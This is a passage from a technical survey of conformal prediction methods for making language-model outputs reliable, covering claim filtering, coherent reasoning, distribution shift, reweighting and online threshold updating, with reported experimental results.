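The methods so far treat a response as a list of separate facts, but users read connected text. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, the filter deleted the statement that the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar had polio as a child. The merged biography still said that he pursued his passion "despite his condition", without naming any condition.

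This slip is harmless, but GPT-4 could also have introduced a false connection between two true claims when it merged them. The guarantee covers the final text only if merging neither adds nor removes a claim. Mohri and Hashimoto told GPT-4 to add nothing. They also suggest showing the list of claims next to the text so that users can check it.

In mathematics, deleting a step can ruin the argument. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a solution derives two expressions for the slope of a line and then sets them equal. The ordinary filter deleted the second expression but kept the step that begins "Setting these equal". Every remaining step was true, but the reader could no longer follow the reasoning.

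They therefore propose a stricter standard called coherent factuality, which requires each step to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the steps before it. GPT-4o draws a graph of which steps depend on which. For each possible cutoff, the filter deletes the steps that score below it and every step that depends on them. Conformal calibration then chooses among the resulting partial solutions. On MATH, 90% of the filtered solutions met this standard, and the filter kept close to 80% of the steps.

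Coherent filtering also left partial solutions that were a better starting point for a second attempt than those from ordinary filtering. Without any filtering, the model got 28% of the problems wrong. When it had to fill in the gaps in its own filtered solutions, the error rate at α = 0.05 fell to 10% with coherent filtering but only to 26% with ordinary filtering. At α = 0.1, the rates were about 11% and 17%.

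*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that this approach assumes access to the true logical dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice. The objection applies mainly to the less laborious way of labelling, which uses the graph to decide whether a partial solution is coherent. If people judge the partial solutions directly, the guarantee holds even with a bad graph, though the filter may then delete more than necessary. Rubin-Toles and colleagues report that GPT-4o struggled to draw graphs for longer solutions. It produced nonsensical graphs for biographies, because biographical facts have no natural logical order.

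In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) select a complete response instead of editing one. They sample 20 responses, score each claim on the assumption that the earlier claims in its response are right, and multiply these scores to get a score for the whole response. The system then picks at random from the responses above a calibrated threshold, with some chance of abstaining instead. In the experiments, abstention had a fixed starting weight of 10%, and the 20 responses shared the other 90%. If all 20 pass, the system abstains 10% of the time. If only one passes, it abstains 69% of the time, and if none do, it always abstains.

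An experiment with Llama-3.3-70B compared posterior sampling with a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter made for the comparison, which deletes whole sentences and skips the merging step. Both methods met their targets. On MATH, the filter left many solutions incomplete once the target reached about 60%. Posterior sampling left fewer incomplete, and when it did answer, its solutions became more likely to reach the right final answer as the target rose.

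The results for biographies were mixed. GPT-5.4 judged the posterior-sampling answers better when abstentions were excluded, but judged the filter's answers better when they were included. The biographies that posterior sampling returned were also slightly less likely to be free of false claims. Posterior sampling's guarantee counts abstentions as correct, so it limits joint error but not selective error.

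## What happens when the questions or the model change

Every guarantee so far requires the calibration examples to be exchangeable with the new cases. Suppose a company calibrates an abstention threshold on its users' questions, nine-tenths of which are easy. With that threshold, the system answers 5% of the easy questions and 55% of the hard ones wrongly, so the joint error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%, which is the target. Then specialists start using the service, and half of the questions are hard. The model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of question stay the same, but the joint error rises to 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 55% = 30%.

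Total variation distance gives a general bound on the loss of coverage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. An error is an event, so if the calibration examples are independent draws, coverage can fall by at most the distance between the calibration data and the new data. Here the distance is 0.4, because the share of hard questions rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes. The bound therefore allows the error rate to rise by up to 40 percentage points, to 50%. The actual rise is half as large because the bound covers the worst case, in which the system gets every added hard question wrong and would have answered every question they replaced correctly.

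This distance is rarely known for text. It depends on the correct answers as well as the prompts, and Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* that nobody can estimate it without answers to the new prompts. Mohri and Hashimoto warned that their guarantee may be lost if the inputs change drastically. In *CoFact*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted prompts from real chatbot users into ten topics and found that each topic's share shifted markedly over time.

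In the example, only the mix of prompts changed, which statisticians call covariate shift. Accuracy on the same prompts can also change. If a new version of the model confidently gave wrong answers to 25% of the easy questions, the error rate on the original mix would be 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 55% = 28%. If hard questions became more common, a user could give more weight to those already in the old calibration set, but reweighting can't account for the new model's mistakes because the set doesn't include them.

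### A different model or dataset

Chen and colleagues tested what happens to claim filtering when a different model writes the responses. They filtered responses from Qwen3-4B using two thresholds, one calibrated on Qwen's responses and the other on the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto labelled. With the GPT-4 threshold, the share of responses free of false claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict, and the drop was clearest on mathematics problems. With some scores based on entailment, the share still met the target, but only because the filter deleted many more true claims. These scores behaved differently when Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M wrote the responses.

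The two calibration sets differed in their labellers as well as their generators. People labelled the GPT-4 claims, while GPT-5-nano labelled Qwen's. A stricter or laxer labeller would also move the threshold, so the change of generator may not explain the whole drop.

In another test, Chen and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rewrite some of the true claims in each response as plausible false ones. They kept a rewritten claim only if a model judged that it might have produced the claim itself. The share of fully correct biographies fell sharply as the share of planted claims rose to 10%, 25% and 50%. One would expect this, because a single false claim is enough to make a biography fail. If each planted claim has a 10% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others, at least one gets through in a 20-claim response 19% of the time when 10% of the claims are planted, 41% when 25% are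 and 65% when 50% are.

Adding planted claims to the calibration set helped only if there were enough of them. With 25% planted claims in the test responses, correctness stayed far below the target when the calibration set had 10%, but returned to the target when it had 25% or 50%. The stricter thresholds left many more responses empty, because the scores did not separate the planted claims from true ones.

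Kotte set abstention thresholds on one dataset and applied them unchanged to another. He applied thresholds for picking out names in news text to social media posts and Wikipedia, and thresholds for trivia questions to Google queries. With a 10% target for selective error, the thresholds missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers, with error rates from 19% to 100%. In four of those 14, the answers that passed the threshold were worse on average than the model's answers as a whole. On the other two transfers, the system answered almost nothing.

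The conditions were hard because the models' base error on the new datasets was between 40% and 84%, so even a perfect score would have required a lot of abstention. Kotte's procedure certified almost no thresholds for these tasks at a 10% target, so many of the transferred thresholds probably had no guarantee even on the data they came from. The experiment shows how badly a threshold can perform on a new dataset, but it is weaker evidence about how much a valid guarantee degrades there.

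### The same model with different settings

The scores can change even if the model and the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) ran eight small models at three levels of numerical precision and four temperatures in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*. Lowering the precision, called quantization, saves memory by storing the model's weights with fewer bits. Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely answers.

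Changing a model's temperature can remove the right answer from a prediction set. Suppose a question has two options, and at temperature 1 the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.75 and the right one 0.25. A prediction set that includes every option with a probability of at least 0.2 contains the right answer. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the probabilities, from 3:1 to 9:1. The right answer's probability drops to 0.1, so the same threshold excludes it.

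Doula and Mühlhäuser tested models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, aiming for 90% coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, coverage averaged 90.2% when they calibrated with the same settings. It averaged 63.9% when they calibrated with the eleven other settings, and 50.8% when they counted only the worst of those for each model. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, the corresponding figures were 91.2%, 82.7% and 78.9%.

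The size of the effect was hard to predict. On DBpedia-14, a text-classification dataset, average coverage with mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. Coverage was most sensitive to a mismatch when the model was used at a low temperature, and coarse quantization could make the effect worse.

If users know the settings in advance, they can calibrate with those settings. If not, they can calibrate separately for each possible setting and use the most cautious threshold. This restored target coverage in nearly all cases but made the prediction sets larger. Pooling the calibration data from all twelve settings fell short, with only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro, because a pooled threshold meets the target on average across the settings rather than for the one in use.

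The tasks all had a fixed list of options, so the same answer key worked for every setting. With free text, a new temperature produces new outputs, and someone has to label them before recalibrating.

### Giving relevant examples more weight

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, corrects for a change in the prompts. It weights each calibration example by its density ratio, which is how common such a prompt is in use divided by how common it was in calibration. In the example at the start of this section, each easy question gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and each hard one 0.5/0.1 = 5. In a calibration set of 100 questions, the 90 easy ones then have a combined weight of 50, as do the 10 hard ones. The weighted error at the old threshold is 30%, so the method chooses a stricter threshold. If the ratios are exact and only the prompts have changed,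 the original guarantee holds.

Weighting makes the calibration set less informative. A common measure of its effective size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 36, so the 100 weighted examples are about as informative as 36 unweighted ones. The method also gives the new prompt a weight and treats its score as infinitely bad. If the new prompt is hard, it has 5/105, or 4.8%, of the total weight, so a 4% error target would force the method to return every candidate answer.

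The main difficulty is estimating the ratios. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), this is ill-posed in high dimensions, and the estimation error voids the guarantee. Lin and colleagues make the estimation easier by converting each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. They then train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones. With equal numbers of both, a calibration prompt gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4 if the classifier gives it an 80% chance of being new. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, so that one extreme ratio cannot make the prediction set include everything.

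Their method needs a batch of new prompts but no answers to them. Its coverage guarantee has a gap that depends on how much the scores differ between the calibration data and the new data. This difference is again unknown, but the gap is small if prompts with similar meanings have similar score distributions.

One study tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and for several models more than half of the pairs were below the target. Weighted conformal prediction raised the median coverage for every model, with the largest gains where coverage had been worst, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger and still left some pairs below 90%.

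Ulmer and colleagues (2024) had earlier applied weights of this kind to text generation, using the calibration examples nearest to the current text. Lin and colleagues object that the weights are heuristic and that the method has no theoretical coverage guarantee.

CoFact applies weighting to claim filtering when prompts arrive one at a time and nobody labels the responses. It runs several estimators of the density ratio, which restart after 1, 2, 4, 8 or more steps. Estimators that restart sooner adapt more quickly, while those that run longer are more stable. CoFact combines them according to their recent performance, then recomputes the weighted cutoff for each prompt.

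Hu and colleagues simulated shifts by mixing two groups of prompts in proportions that changed gradually, periodically or at random over 2,000 steps. The target was for 90% of responses to contain no false claims. The table gives the range over four patterns of change.

| Data | Method | Responses with no false claims | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Fixed cutoff | 81–83% | 91% |
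| Medical questions | Group-conditional cutoff | 94–95% | 36–40% |
| Medical questions | CoFact | 89–90% | 71–72% |
| Biographies | Fixed cutoff | 88% | 78% |
| Biographies | Group-conditional cutoff | 72–73% | 91% |
| Biographies | CoFact | 90% | 75% |

The guarantee of Cherian and colleagues' group-conditional cutoff should still hold when the mix of its specified groups changes. But the method protected poorly against these shifts, deleting too many claims on one dataset and too few on the other. CoFact came close to the target on both. On the medical questions, it did so by deleting about 20 percentage points more of the claims than the fixed cutoff.

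Hu and colleagues also used the real chatbot prompts in the order users sent them, calibrating on the first half and testing on the second. CoFact fell short of the target for the first 50 steps, much like the fixed cutoff, so it gives little protection to a user who arrives just after a change. It came close to the target after about 150 steps.

The theory bounds the gap between the average error rate and the target. One term of the bound is proportional to (V/T)^(2/3), where V is the total movement of the prompt distribution over T steps. This term vanishes if the drift slows down, but if the prompts keep changing at a steady rate, V grows as fast as T, and the bound no longer shows that the error rate approaches the target. The proof also assumes that a given response to a given prompt is as likely to contain a false claim as it was during calibration, so it doesn't cover changes in accuracy.

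Even when only the prompts change, a useful guarantee may be impossible. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) considers an operator who wants to limit selective error and also answer a minimum share of the new questions. The paper proves that if the operator knows only an upper limit on the density ratio, no amount of data is enough in general to certify both. Its practical method assumes that the shift changes only the proportions of groups fixed in advance. The method uses labelled old examples to check the error rate and unlabelled new prompts to check the share answered. If it cannot certify both, it issues no certificate.

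Across 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued certificates in 583 when it had the exact ratios, but in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certificates were wrong. In a test that went from SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia passages to NewsQA's questions about news articles, the method did not issue a certificate.

### Learning from new labels

If accuracy on the same prompts has changed, only new labels can reveal it. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, uses each label as it arrives. For a system that answers when its score is at least λ, the update is

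λ_new = λ_old + γ(error − α),

where the error is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and any other outcome lowers it by 0.001. The threshold is stable only when about one question in ten gets a wrong answer.

Adding up T updates shows that the average error exceeds α by the net rise in the threshold divided by γT. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can hardly rise above 1, because above that point the system stops answering and makes no errors. The average joint error is therefore at most about 15% after 2,000 questions and about 10.5% after 20,000, however the questions or the model change. This bound limits only the average over time, so errors can still cluster after a sudden change, and it doesn't apply to selective error. The method also needs a label for every answer, and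 Hu and colleagues note that such feedback is often late or missing for language models.

Kotte reports that online updating missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers, just as the fixed threshold did. However, the update printed in the paper has its sign reversed. The system answers when the score is above the threshold, and the update lowers the threshold after an error, so mistakes would lead to more answers. The pseudocode and the proof in the appendix repeat this rule. In one run, the system answered 99% of the inputs with an average error of 53%. A rule that raised the threshold after errors would soon have prevented this. Neither these failures nor the better results that Kotte reports for gradual shifts are therefore good evidence about whether online updating works. The fixed-threshold results don't depend on the update.

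Kotte also tested a monitor that withholds answers whenever the labels so far do not support the target. It had no violations on the 16 transfers, where the abstention floor required it to withhold at least a third of outputs in the easiest case and at least 82% in the hardest. On easier combinations of data and target, it let through 65–97% of outputs.

The monitor needs labels for the questions the system declines as well as for those it answers. Kotte proves that if a system receives labels only for its own answers, it cannot guarantee its selective error under arbitrary shifts unless it never answers. Once such a system stops answering, it gets no evidence about whether it is safe to start again. Someone has to keep checking the withheld answers, which removes part of the benefit of automation.

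Alarms that use only the inputs and outputs require fewer resources. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as where to route a customer's message. Its system certifies an abstention threshold with Learn then Test and monitors for drift. If an input looks unfamiliar or the stream triggers an alarm, the system switches to the stricter of two certified thresholds. When labelled data from a new source arrive, it certifies a threshold for that source.

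Saeed and colleagues tested nine shifted datasets with three training runs each, using a 10% target for selective error. The full system exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and in 6 of 27 with a 4-billion-parameter model. Ordinary conformal sets, which answered only when a single option remained, exceeded it in 14 and 9 tests, although they control coverage rather than selective error. Switching thresholds did not change the full system's counts, which were also 4 and 6 with the normal threshold alone. Using the stricter threshold for every input reduced the failures to 3 and 2, but the larger model then answered 53% of the shifted inputs instead of 60%. They found this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

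The most direct fix is to recalibrate on a labelled sample of the new cases, using answers from the current model with its current settings. The calibration examples are then exchangeable with the new cases again, as long as conditions stay the same. Recalibration handles changes in both prompts and accuracy without density ratios, but it cannot improve a score that no longer separates right answers from wrong ones. On Banking77, a set of customer questions with 77 possible intents, and on a set of financial tweets, even the 5% of decisions in which Saeed and colleagues' smaller model was most confident were wrong 30–60% of the time. Recalibrating to a 10% error target would therefore mean withholding nearly all of the model's decisions.
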